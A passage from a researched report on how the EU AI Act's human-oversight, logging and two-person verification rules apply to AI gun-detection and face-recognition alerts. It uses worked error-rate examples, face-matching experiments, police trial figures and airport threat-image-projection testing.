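Point (d) is the ability to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The console needs a cancel option that is as easy to use as the confirm option. Operators also need a manager who will back them when they cancel an alert, because someone who expects blame for every cancellation can't freely override the system. Reversing an output requires more than disregarding it. At Kenwood, the reviewers correctly disregarded the alert, but nobody reversed its effects.

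Point (e) is the ability to intervene in the system's operation or to stop it, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Stopping a machine tool is usually safe, but when a gun detector stops, no alerts arrive and the control room looks the same as it does on a quiet day. The safe state therefore has to include a clear "detection off" notice, continued recording, and someone to watch the most important cameras live. AESIA similarly recommends a plan for keeping the wider process going after the system is switched off.

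Paragraph 5 adds a second human check for remote biometric identification, which the next section discusses.

### Do keyframes and reasoning trails meet the requirement?

Article 14 does not mention keyframes, clips or reasoning trails. Point (c) comes closest, giving the available "interpretation tools and methods" as an example of something to take into account. Including a reasoning trail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a provider to comply with the article.

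Oversight of visual alerts is unlikely to be effective unless operators can see the relevant footage. An operator who receives only the words "gun, platform 2" has no reason to disregard the alert except a general distrust of the software, so the power in point (d) would be of little use. Students in Manzey's experiments made better decisions in most conditions when they could check an alarm against evidence.

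Keyframes alone are a weaker safeguard, because a one-sided selection can leave out the evidence that would justify an override. No selection of frames helps when the software misses a gun, and under point (a), people should also be able to detect such faults.

A processing log directly supports points (a) and (c) because it records what the software did. A written account may not support them as well, because it often has little connection to the alert. A provider who presents such an account as the reason for an alert may make the output harder to interpret correctly, which is the opposite of what point (c) requires. Labelling the account as a description of the picture, with links to frames, would avoid the false claim and keep most of the benefit.

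The Spanish guidance on explanations may mislead providers. AESIA recommends explaining results in natural language adapted to each kind of user, and explaining how a different input would have changed the result. Its examples are an insulin pump and a system that awards public aid. These use quantities such as blood readings and income, so a provider can change an input and see whether the result changes. For video, the provider would have to remove the detected object from the footage and rerun the detector, as in the tests described in the previous section. Without that work, a fluent paragraph would satisfy the guide's wording, but the operator would learn nothing about the alert from it.

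A model's written description of a scene can affect how the Act classifies the system. The Act treats software as emotion recognition if its purpose is to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, and this use is high-risk where it is legal. The European Commission counts facial expressions, posture and movement as biometric data for this purpose. A vision-language model that writes "the man looks angry and is about to attack" is making such an inference. One such sentence probably would not change the system's intended purpose, but a provider that advertised the detection of aggressive moods from faces and gestures could hardly claim that the inference was unintended. Instructing the model to describe only visible objects and actions reduces this legal risk and gives the operator a description they can check.

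Faithfulness also matters because Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in decisions that seriously affected them. A deployer that copied an unfaithful account into its reply would give a false explanation, perhaps without knowing it.

### Instructions and logs

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that explain the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs and how the deployer can collect and read the logs.

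A control room would learn very little from a stated accuracy of 99%. At the invented station, a program that never raised an alert would be correct for 999,999 of every million sightings and would miss every gun. The Act requires the provider to state accuracy metrics but does not specify which ones. Useful instructions would give the hit rate and false alarm rate at the threshold the deployer will use, and the number and kind of images used to measure them. The deployer could then estimate its workload before buying.

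Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. It lists the entries that the log must contain only for remote biometric identification. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action the person finally took. Judging a confirmation step requires at least these two entries, because a log of alerts alone can't show whether anyone ever disagreed with one.

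A supervisor can learn more from the log if it records how long each decision took. Suppose a console plays a ten-second clip with each alert, and the log shows that an operator confirmed 40 alerts in a row within three seconds each. The operator cannot have watched the full clips before deciding. They may have recognised the objects at a glance, but the supervisor would have good reason to ask. The log should also record whether the operator opened another camera view.

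Article 12 does not require a provider to record calls made outside its system, such as the principal's call at Kenwood. The deployer would have to connect the console's log with the police dispatcher's records, and data protection law would limit what it could keep and share.

### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, inform the provider of risks, suspend use if the system appears dangerous, and report serious incidents. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. For a camera system, that could mean moving a camera that is too far away to show a person's hands.

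The Act does not define the four terms in its staffing rule, so these are interpretations of what they mean in a control room. Competence includes knowing what a real gun looks like in a poor-quality image. Training should cover the software's typical errors, and the deployer should be able to prove that people attended, which Baltimore County could not do. Authority means that an operator can cancel an alert without asking permission. Support plausibly includes having someone else to answer the telephone.

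The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That may be too short, since the student who sued over the Antioch shooting did so about 16 months later. A log entry that points to a video frame is useless once the recorder has overwritten that frame. An organisation could preserve the clip whenever an alert leads to a callout, a complaint or a disputed cancellation, and delete the rest of the footage on its normal schedule.

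Deployers of most Annex III systems also generally have to tell the people on camera that the system is in use if it makes or assists decisions about them. Employers have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and public bodies have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using most Annex III systems.

### Who is responsible for automation bias?

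Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the provider controls only some of the causes of that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list interface design and the content of the instructions as things a provider can change. Tiredness, workload, accountability and the social environment depend mostly on the deployer.

The Act does not expressly make deployers responsible for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still share that responsibility, because the competence, training and support required by Article 26 only make sense in light of the aims of oversight under Article 14. They call this reading plausible, and no court has yet confirmed it.

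A partial remedy in the Act weakens their criticism somewhat. Under Article 14(3), a provider can identify staffing measures and put them in the instructions, which Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow. If the instructions for the station's console limited each operator to 15 alerts an hour, exceeding that limit would be a breach. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out such measures, so a deployer might contest a rigid limit. The provider also has little reason to set one, since a product that needs two operators is harder to sell than a competitor's that supposedly needs one.

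Even when it is clear who bears the duty, enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A company could satisfy a lenient inspector by showing that every operator had read a page about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that standard because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A company that breaches its duties as a provider or deployer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

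One false confirmation will rarely prove the bias, because even an attentive operator who confirms 2% of false alerts will confirm about four in every 200. Twenty in 200 would be hard to attribute to chance, but the cause might be poor pictures or a new kind of umbrella. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will depend mainly on experts who review the documentation, the instructions and the times of decisions. The optional details in the log are therefore legally important.

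They also point out that nobody can identify a biased decision without knowing the correct one. Their example is a hiring system, for which the provider, the deployer and a court may each define fairness differently. When the software flags a suspected gun, the guard who reaches the platform can usually tell whether it is one. It is much harder to establish afterwards whether a man who was pacing was "behaving suspiciously", and so whether an operator was wrong to agree with the software.

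Another objection is that the Act names only one bias, over-reliance on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may protect themselves by encouraging operators to doubt the system, leaving deployers to bear the consequences when operators reject correct outputs. This is a serious concern in gun detection, because operators may already dismiss real alerts out of habit, and many console warnings about over-reliance could make that worse. The Act offers some protection, because points (a) and (c) require operators to understand the system's capacities and interpret its output correctly, and an operator who ignores nearly every alert does neither.

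### The unfinished European standard

Laux and Ruschemeier propose addressing these problems through harmonised standards, the technical documents that explain how to meet the Act's requirements. The standards would refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, and would ideally cover both providers and deployers. The most rigorous version would require an organisation to test its oversight arrangements for bias. They doubt that European legislators or standards bodies would impose such a costly rule on every high-risk system, and suggest a checklist reviewed by psychologists as a cheaper alternative.

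The experiments described earlier support following the research, because they suggest that access to evidence and a manageable workload matter more than the awareness that Article 14 emphasises. A checklist based on those findings would include the number of other tasks the operator has, which Article 14 doesn't mention. The weakness of the proposal is that "the state of research" keeps changing. A small security firm can't be expected to follow the psychology journals, and experts hired by opposing sides could cite different studies. Laux and Ruschemeier also acknowledge that industry may have too much influence over standards.

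The relevant draft standard is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, AESIA described it as still under development. Once the Commission publishes a finished standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider could use another method but would have to show that it worked.

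AESIA wrote its own guide for use until the standards arrive. The guide is not binding, and the agency plans to revise it in response to the Omnibus. It is more specific than the Act about when a person should step in. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends "human in the loop", in which a person validates each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. AESIA is wary of "human on the loop", in which the system acts and a person can reverse the action afterwards, because some harm is hard to undo. The recommendation matches the confirmation step in this reference, but the guide does not resolve the conflict between careful review and an emergency that lasts only seconds. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on human oversight and the other duties, which may resolve it.

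Buyers can set requirements by contract without waiting for any of these documents. The European Commission notes that operators of critical infrastructure can require compliance with the high-risk rules in their purchase contracts. A school or railway could do the same for a gun detector that falls outside those rules, and ask for measured error rates, a log of human decisions, cancellations that reach every recipient and a forced-error mode. A contract can also set limits that the Act leaves open, such as the maximum number of alerts one operator may have to handle in an hour.

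## When the alert names a person, does a second checker prevent mistakes?

A second checker prevents many mistakes if the two checkers tend to make different ones, but few if the same picture misleads them both. The EU AI Act requires a second check of most face-recognition alerts outside policing and border control. Most of the evidence on whether a second check works comes from experiments that organised the checking differently from what the Act requires.

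### Comparing a face with a photograph

A face-recognition system turns each passing face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for everyone on a watchlist. When two lists are similar enough, the console shows the live image beside the stored photograph, often with a similarity score and the reason the person is on the watchlist. The operator then judges whether both pictures show the same person.

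Another camera view often shows whether a gun alert is correct, but more footage of a face only gives the checker more pictures to compare with the stored photograph. Confirming the person's identity may require someone to stop them and ask for identification, but the second check is meant to spare innocent people from being stopped.

False alerts also depend on the length of the watchlist. If the software wrongly matches a share f of all comparisons between strangers, and the list has W names, a passer-by who is not on it sets off a false alert with a probability of

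1 − (1 − f)^W ≈ fW

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, and the approximation holds when fW is small. With a hypothetical f of 1 in 100 million, a list of 1,000 names gives one false alert per 100,000 passers-by, and a list of 10,000 gives one per 10,000. Adding names therefore creates more work for a force's checkers even if the software stays the same.

People are bad at matching strangers' faces. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (2026) puts average accuracy in laboratory tests at between 60% and 90%, usually with good photographs and often with no time limit. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite average error rates of around 30% even for professional facial examiners on simulated searches. The operator at the invented station, who confirms only 2% of false alerts, would be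 exceptional.

### The two-person rule and its exception

Article 14(5) of the Act, in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, applies to remote biometric identification, such as ceiling cameras that compare shoppers with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If only one guard confirms a match before ejecting the customer, the shop has not complied, even if the match was correct.

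The Act does not define "separately". Two guards who study the screen together and agree have probably not verified the match separately. It is less clear whether guards who look one after the other have done so if the second knows the first one's answer, because the Act does not expressly require anyone to hide it.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. On this wording, a police force can't exempt itself just because it is short of staff. But a country that grants the exemption removes the second checker from settings where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The best argument for the exemption is speed, since a wanted person may be gone before a second officer checks the match. Shops have the same problem, although they usually have less to lose.

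Under Article 12(3), the log must record when the system was in use, the database it searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. The log does not have to record what each person decided, or when. Without those entries, an inspector can't tell whether both people checked the match or one checked it and the other agreed automatically.

For police searches, other provisions require approval from a court or an independent authority. Article 5 allows police to identify people in public places in real time only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, averting an imminent threat to life or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, each use should have its own authorisation, which police must request within 24 hours in an emergency.

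Police who search recorded material for a particular suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, under Article 26(10) (European Commission's *Article 26*). This requirement does not apply when police first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. A judge who approves a search decides whether it is justified but does not compare the faces, so authorisation can't replace a second checker.

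### What one checker adds

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether a displayed verdict changes what people see. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces, while the others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or from another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels carried no information.

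| Label | Real matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The volunteers could tell the faces apart about equally well with and without labels. The labels created a moderate bias by changing how much similarity the volunteers required before accepting a match. Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step on their seven-point scale of certainty, but the average rating moved by only 0.39 of a step.

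Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, although the volunteers were more likely to distrust other people (18%) than computers (8%). This suggests that under the two-person rule, a colleague's verdict can sway the second checker as much as the software's can.

Ignoring the labels was the best policy in this experiment, though some deference makes sense when software is usually right. Deference seems to grow when checking is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software influenced people more when masks covered part of the face, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports the same when people have to hurry. Operators watching a winter crowd have to check partly covered faces quickly.

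Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six of ten test deployments in London, where matches went through a single stage of human review. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* covers 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the software had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

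Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that only eight of the 42 matches (19%) were correct, and that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. Among the people stopped after officers reviewed the matches, 36% had been correctly identified. Officers rejected 16 matches, and nobody could confirm that these were wrong once the people had walked on. If all 16 were wrong, the officers let through 14 of 30 false matches, or nearly half, compared with 2% at the invented station.

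### Police figures and decisions in 2025 and 2026

Police forces now report far fewer false alerts. The Metropolitan Police counted 12 in 2025 from more than three million scanned faces, and said none led to an arrest (Biometric Update, *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*). The campaign group Big Brother Watch puts the number of faces scanned that year at 4.2 million (*The fight against facial recognition isn’t over*), so the two may have counted different periods. Greater Manchester Police report one misidentification in more than a million scans (Biometric Update, *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*).

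These rates use every scanned face as the denominator, which makes almost any system look excellent. Figures from a 2026 police trial in Western Australia also show errors as a share of alerts. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that police made more than 905,000 scans and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The force published an error rate of 0.0009% of scans, but about 4% of the alerts were wrong, which gives a positive predictive value of 96%. That is much higher than the 19% in the London trials, though the forces counted their own errors.

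A false alert can do harm even without an arrest. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with an anti-knife-crime charity, outside London Bridge station after the system wrongly matched him with his brother. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, writes that they held him for 30 minutes and tried to take his fingerprints. A second checker might well have confirmed the match, because people can also mistake one brother for another.

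Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in the High Court, which ruled against them in April 2026. The court found that the policy sufficiently limits where officers can use the cameras and whom they can look for (Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*). It did not test how well officers check matches. Thompson plans to appeal, and the force has paid him a settlement in a separate claim for damages.

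The force is moving closer to a control-room model. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, staff remotely monitored cameras on street furniture while officers waited nearby. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

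Searches of recorded images have caused more serious mistakes. UK police run more than 25,000 a month, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away. He says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger. Thames Valley Police say the facial recognition match provided intelligence but did not determine the arrest (Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*). If so, the human decision was wrong as well as the software's match.

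The police inspectorate for England and Wales has since found wider problems with such searches. According to Big Brother Watch's summary of its report, some officers treated the similarity score as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries, and forces did not record how they used the technology. A second checker who also trusted the score would not have caught its mistakes. The government closed a consultation on the subject in February 2026 and has promised legislation, but for now British police still work mainly under their own policies.

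### When a partner helps

In *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) found that students matched faces more accurately in pairs than alone. Partners sat at one screen, discussed each pair of photographs and gave a joint answer. Students who worked individually with an experimenter in the room did no better than those who were entirely alone, so another person's presence alone does not explain the benefit.

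With standard test photographs, the better partner in each pair averaged 90.6% alone and the pairs averaged 93.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. With harder photographs, the averages were 80.6% and 86.7%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The pairs therefore did more than adopt the better partner's answers. The weaker partners also did better alone afterwards, while students who only practised alone did not improve.

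Control rooms could use the joint decision-making in Dowsett and Burton's study as training, but the study is weak support for Article 14(5). The students reached one answer together, which the article seems to rule out with the word "separately". They also saw no software verdict that could have swayed them.

Separate judgements can help too. Dowsett and Burton cite a study by White and colleagues that pooled answers from people who had worked alone and found nearly perfect accuracy with groups of 32. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018) also reports gains from statistically combining team members' decisions. But adding a second checker makes a group of only two, and pooling answers is different from requiring both people to say yes.

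The evidence from automated monitoring is less encouraging. The flight simulation described earlier compared 48 individuals with 48 two-person crews, and the crews made as many errors as the individuals (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Automation bias and errors*, 2000). Skitka reported to NASA that a parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews.

The division of labour may explain the different results. In Skitka's study, the pilot pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems. Nobody asked the co-pilot to judge each message. Dowsett and Burton's partners had no other work and had to agree on every answer. A second checker who also answers the telephone is more like the co-pilot. People may also try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment in which three-person groups watching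 for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as individuals.

### How much independence is enough?

At the invented station, the benefit of a second checker depends heavily on the two people making different mistakes. For every million sightings, one of them a real gun, the first operator confirms two false alerts and 0.90 true ones. Suppose a second checker reviews these and also confirms 95% of the true ones. The result then depends on how many of the two false alerts the second checker also confirms.

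| Arrangement | False alerts confirmed | Real guns confirmed | Confirmed alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 2 | 0.90 | 31% |
| Second checker with independent errors | 0.04 | 0.86 | 96% |
| Second checker who repeats half of the first one's false confirmations | 1 | 0.86 | 46% |

If the two checkers' errors are independent, the second passes 2% of the two false alerts, or 0.04, and about 96% of the alerts that pass both checks are correct (0.86 / 0.90). If the second checker passes half of the false alerts, one remains and the share of correct alerts is 46% (0.86 / 1.86). To keep that share at 90%, the second checker could repeat no more than about one in 21 of the first checker's false confirmations. Real pairs will find that difficult, because an image that has already fooled the software and one person is unusually misleading.

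Howard's figures help show how much of this problem comes from knowing the first verdict. Volunteers who read "same person" accepted about 1.3 times as many false matches as those who saw no label. If a visible verdict had the same effect on the station's second checker, the checker would confirm 2.6% of false alerts instead of 2%, and the share of confirmed alerts that are real would fall only from 96% to 94%.

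Looking at the same picture therefore probably reduces the second checker's independence more than seeing the first checker's verdict does. But Howard's volunteers had no reason to trust the stranger who supposedly wrote the labels. A junior guard may simply agree if they know that the supervisor has already confirmed the match and is usually right.

### Hiding the verdict and the score

Hiding the first checker's verdict takes little effort, but a second checker who receives only confirmed matches can tell what it was. The console therefore has to send the second checker some matches that the first cancelled, too. It should also store each person's answer before showing them the other's, and record both answers by name so neither has an excuse to leave the work to the other.

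The evidence for hiding the software's score is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka had 149 people compare an image of a criminal with three similar-looking candidates, each with a randomly assigned confidence score. People rated the candidate with a score of 98 as more similar to the criminal (4.21 on a seven-point scale) than the one with 84 (3.20). But they picked the three candidates as the culprit almost equally often, whatever their scores. Only about a quarter correctly said that none of them matched.

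In a second task, a supposed criminal record did affect the choice. People most often picked the candidate randomly described as convicted of similar crimes. A checker can compare two faces without knowing why someone is on the watchlist, so the console should also leave out the alleged offence, at least until the checker has answered.

Withholding the software's verdict can also remove useful help. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 80 people judge 160 pairs of faces with advice that was right 92.5% of the time. They saw the advice immediately for half of the pairs and had to ask for it for the rest, which they did 27% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way, but people did better with immediate advice when it was right. They did slightly better having to ask when the advice was wrong, though there were too few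 of those cases to be confident in the difference.

A reasonable compromise is to let the first checker see the score and hide it from the second. The second checker could also start from a different video frame or another stored photograph, so that both people don't make the same mistake because of one misleading angle. Neither arrangement would help them tell a man from a brother who looks like him.

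### The price in time and missed matches

The second checker at the invented station spends two minutes on each alert, so reviewing the 2.9 alerts that the first checker confirms per million sightings takes about six minutes. Reviewing an equal number of cancelled alerts as well brings this to about 12 minutes. The delay to each alert is a bigger drawback, because a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 42 metres during a 30-second check. If both checkers review each alert at the same time, the response waits only for the slower one, but the second checker must then review all 101 alerts, which takes another three hours and 22 minutes of staff time.

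Requiring two people to agree also means missing more real matches. In the station example, the chance of confirming a real gun falls only from 90% to 86%, because the hypothetical operators are so accurate. The next table uses the rates of Howard's volunteers who saw no labels and assumes that the checkers' errors are independent.

| Rule | Real matches confirmed | False matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
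| One checker | 70% | 19% |
| Two checkers who must both agree | 49% | 3.6% |
| Any two out of three checkers | 78% | 9.5% |

Two checkers with this level of skill would miss half of the real matches. Of the Western Australian alerts, 201 were correct and eight were wrong. A second checker would prevent about 1.2 wrongful confirmations among them and lose about 42 correct ones. Trained staff should do better than volunteers who faced deliberately difficult pairs, but the trade-off remains. The extra missed matches may be acceptable if the list contains suspected shoplifters, but unacceptable if it contains people who have threatened to kill someone.

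Requiring two confirmations from three checkers improves on one person in both columns and arguably satisfies the wording of Article 14(5). The third checker is needed only when the first two disagree. The organisation should fix the number of checkers in advance, because asking colleagues until two of them say yes would defeat the purpose of the rule.

When there is time, evidence from outside the images is better than a second checker. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after she was arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 following a false match in a Maryland fraud case. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland, which comparing photographs could not have revealed. A 2024 settlement requires Detroit police to have independent evidence beyond a facial-recognition lead before they seek an arrest warrant. On the street, an identity document can serve the same purpose if officers are willing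 to believe it. Shaun Thompson says he showed officers his bank cards and passport but could not convince them that the software was wrong.

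## How can an organisation test whether its human check works?

An organisation can test its human check by giving operators alerts whose correct answers it already knows, then counting how many real threats and how many harmless objects they confirm. The console's log can't replace this test, because nobody has established the right answer for most of its alerts. The log does show what share of alerts operators cancel (the override rate) and what share they agree with, but both figures depend heavily on how often the system is right.

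At the invented station, about 0.9% of alerts are for real guns. An operator who confirms 95% of those and 2% of the false ones cancels about 97% of all alerts, which is their override rate. At a site where 90% of alerts were real, the same operator would cancel about 14%. A manager comparing the two rates might suspect careless approval at the second site, although the operator is equally good at both. An operator at the first station who cancelled every alert unread would miss every gun, but their override rate would be 100%, only three points above the careful operator's.

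A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating. If it drops from 97% to 80% in a week, something about the software, the cameras or the staff has changed.

### Two operators and 200 clips

Suppose that two operators each review the same 200 clips, all flagged by the system. Forty show real threats and 160 show harmless objects.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats confirmed | 34 of 40 (85%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
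| Harmless clips confirmed | 16 of 160 (10%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Agreement with the system | 25% | 79.5% |
| Correct decisions | 89% | 39.5% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Sensitivity, written d', measures how well a person tells the two kinds of clip apart:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

d' is based on a model in which every clip gives the operator an impression of how gun-like the object is. The impressions from harmless clips form a bell curve, and those from real threats form a second curve further up the scale. The operator confirms anything above some cutoff. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Fifty per cent gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 10% gives −1.28. The difference between the two z values is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A d' of zero means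 that the operator can't tell guns from umbrellas at all.

For operator A, d' is 1.04 − (−1.28), or 2.32. For operator B, it is 1.96 − 0.67, or 1.29.

B caught five more threats than A, which matters to an organisation that fears a missed gun above all, but A could catch as many by lowering the cutoff. With A's d' of 2.32, a hit rate of 97.5% would mean a false alarm rate of about 36%, less than half of B's. A therefore only needs to be told to confirm alerts more readily, whereas B needs training, clearer pictures or fewer other tasks.

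The formula assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. This seems to be wrong for X-ray images, where impressions of bags with a prohibited item vary more than impressions of harmless bags (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*). A related measure, d<sub>a</sub>, allows for the difference. With the ratio of widths that Buser cites for X-ray images, 0.6, A would score 2.2 and B 1.9, a much smaller lead for A. The ratio for gun alerts may be different, so an organisation should report the hit rate and the false alarm rate next to any single score.

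Perfect results need a small correction, because z is infinite at 100%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard one, deducting half a case so that 40 hits out of 40 count as 39.5.

### How many clips are enough?

An operator who catches all the threats in 30 clips may still miss almost one in ten. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in 30 independent clips is (1 − m)^30. That chance is still 5% when m is 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the test can't rule out a miss rate that high. As a rule of thumb, a test of n clips with no misses rules out only miss rates above about 3/n, so ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 clips.

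Even the gap between A's six misses and B's one could be due to chance. If the two were equally good at catching threats, a gap at least that large would appear in about one test in nine. The gap between 16 and 120 false confirmations is far too large to be due to chance.

The clips also have to vary, because thirty recordings of one actor with one replica pistol on one platform mostly test whether the operator recognises that scene.

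### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have tested people this way for years, using a technique called threat image projection. It inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener, the officer who reads the images, sees something suspicious, he or she presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictional. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors, before airport screening began.

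The best evidence that scores on fictional threats reflect how well screeners detect real ones comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025). *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport had also run covert tests, sending people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of success in these tests.

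However, a high score on fictional threats does not mean that screeners will detect real ones at the same rate. Screeners caught more of the fictional threats than of the real objects, partly because some of the images were too easy. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

They also worked out how many tests each person needs. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from true differences between them rather than chance. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Scores that have consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 214 threats on average. As scores rose over the four years, the tests distinguished less well between people, and by the last six months even a reliability of 0.7 required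 189 threats. Replacing the easiest images when average hit rates approach 90% remedies this.

A control room could take months to collect that many. The airport inserted threats into 2.9% of images. At about that rate, a room with 100 alerts a day would run three tests a day, and each of six operators would see about 90 in six months. The Baltimore County schools, which had 12 false alerts a day according to the students' lawyer, would need about nine months to run 100 tests across the whole team. Small teams will therefore learn more from occasional sessions with many recorded clips.

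The airport could not measure false alarms, because its system counted all rejected bags together, including those that were rightly searched, for instance because they held large bottles of liquid. False alarms are easier to measure in control rooms. Nearly all live alerts there are harmless, so if responders report what they found, the organisation can use the log to get a fair estimate of how many harmless alerts each operator confirms. The tests then mainly need to add alerts that show real guns.

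### Rare threats and flattering tests

A test with many threats makes operators look better than they are. The earlier luggage experiments showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The analysis may overstate the shift, since smaller studies reported larger effects. Real guns make up fewer than one in 100 of the station's alerts, and few of the experiments used targets that rare.

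If operator A's cutoff rose by one standard deviation in live work, A's hit rate would fall from 85% to 51% and the false alarm rate from 10% to about 1%, but d' would stay at 2.32. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* gives a real example from face matching, in which participants in one experiment missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were.

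Test cases mixed into live work avoid much of this problem because threats stay fairly rare. They may also improve the work by making threats seem more common. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) describes a simulation in which 108 people watched four camera views for two hours while counting and sorting hats. Those who saw two threats missed about 45%, and those who saw 25 missed a quarter. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

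The improvement may not extend to threats that the tests leave out, so operators tested only with pistols may get no better at noticing knives. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a rare T or O and mixed in extra screens that always contained a target. The students found more of the rare targets without raising more false alarms. But when every extra screen contained the same target, they got no better at finding the other one.

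Two other experiments are less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) added so many known targets to simulated scans that 44% of the images contained one. In their more realistic experiment, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. Their sensitivity was about the same as that of a system in which two people read each scan. Some participants in what appears to be Donald's experiment with the diamond-plant video also saw graphic objects inserted into the picture. *CCTV: A challenging case for threat image projection implementation* reports no statistically significant improvement from the insertions.

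That last result concerns people searching live video, where an inserted object has to look natural in a moving scene. A test alert is easier to fake convincingly because it can arrive on an ordinary alert card with a complete recorded clip. The clip must suit the camera, the weather and the time of day, and footage from the neighbouring cameras must match it. Otherwise, an operator who cross-checks properly will discover the test by opening camera 15.

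### Keeping a test from becoming an emergency

A screener who spots a fictional gun has to look at the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real one. A console could follow a similar procedure:

1. Attach a hidden test mark to the alert. The part of the system that contacts guards, police and staff telephones, or locks doors, must refuse to act on any alert with that mark.
2. Once the operator has decided, or the time limit has run out, reveal the test and return to the live picture, which the operator then checks afresh.
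3. Withdraw the test if a real alert arrives while it is open.
4. Give the duty supervisor and the police dispatcher the reference numbers of the day's tests, because an operator who sees a gun may reach for the telephone instead of the button.

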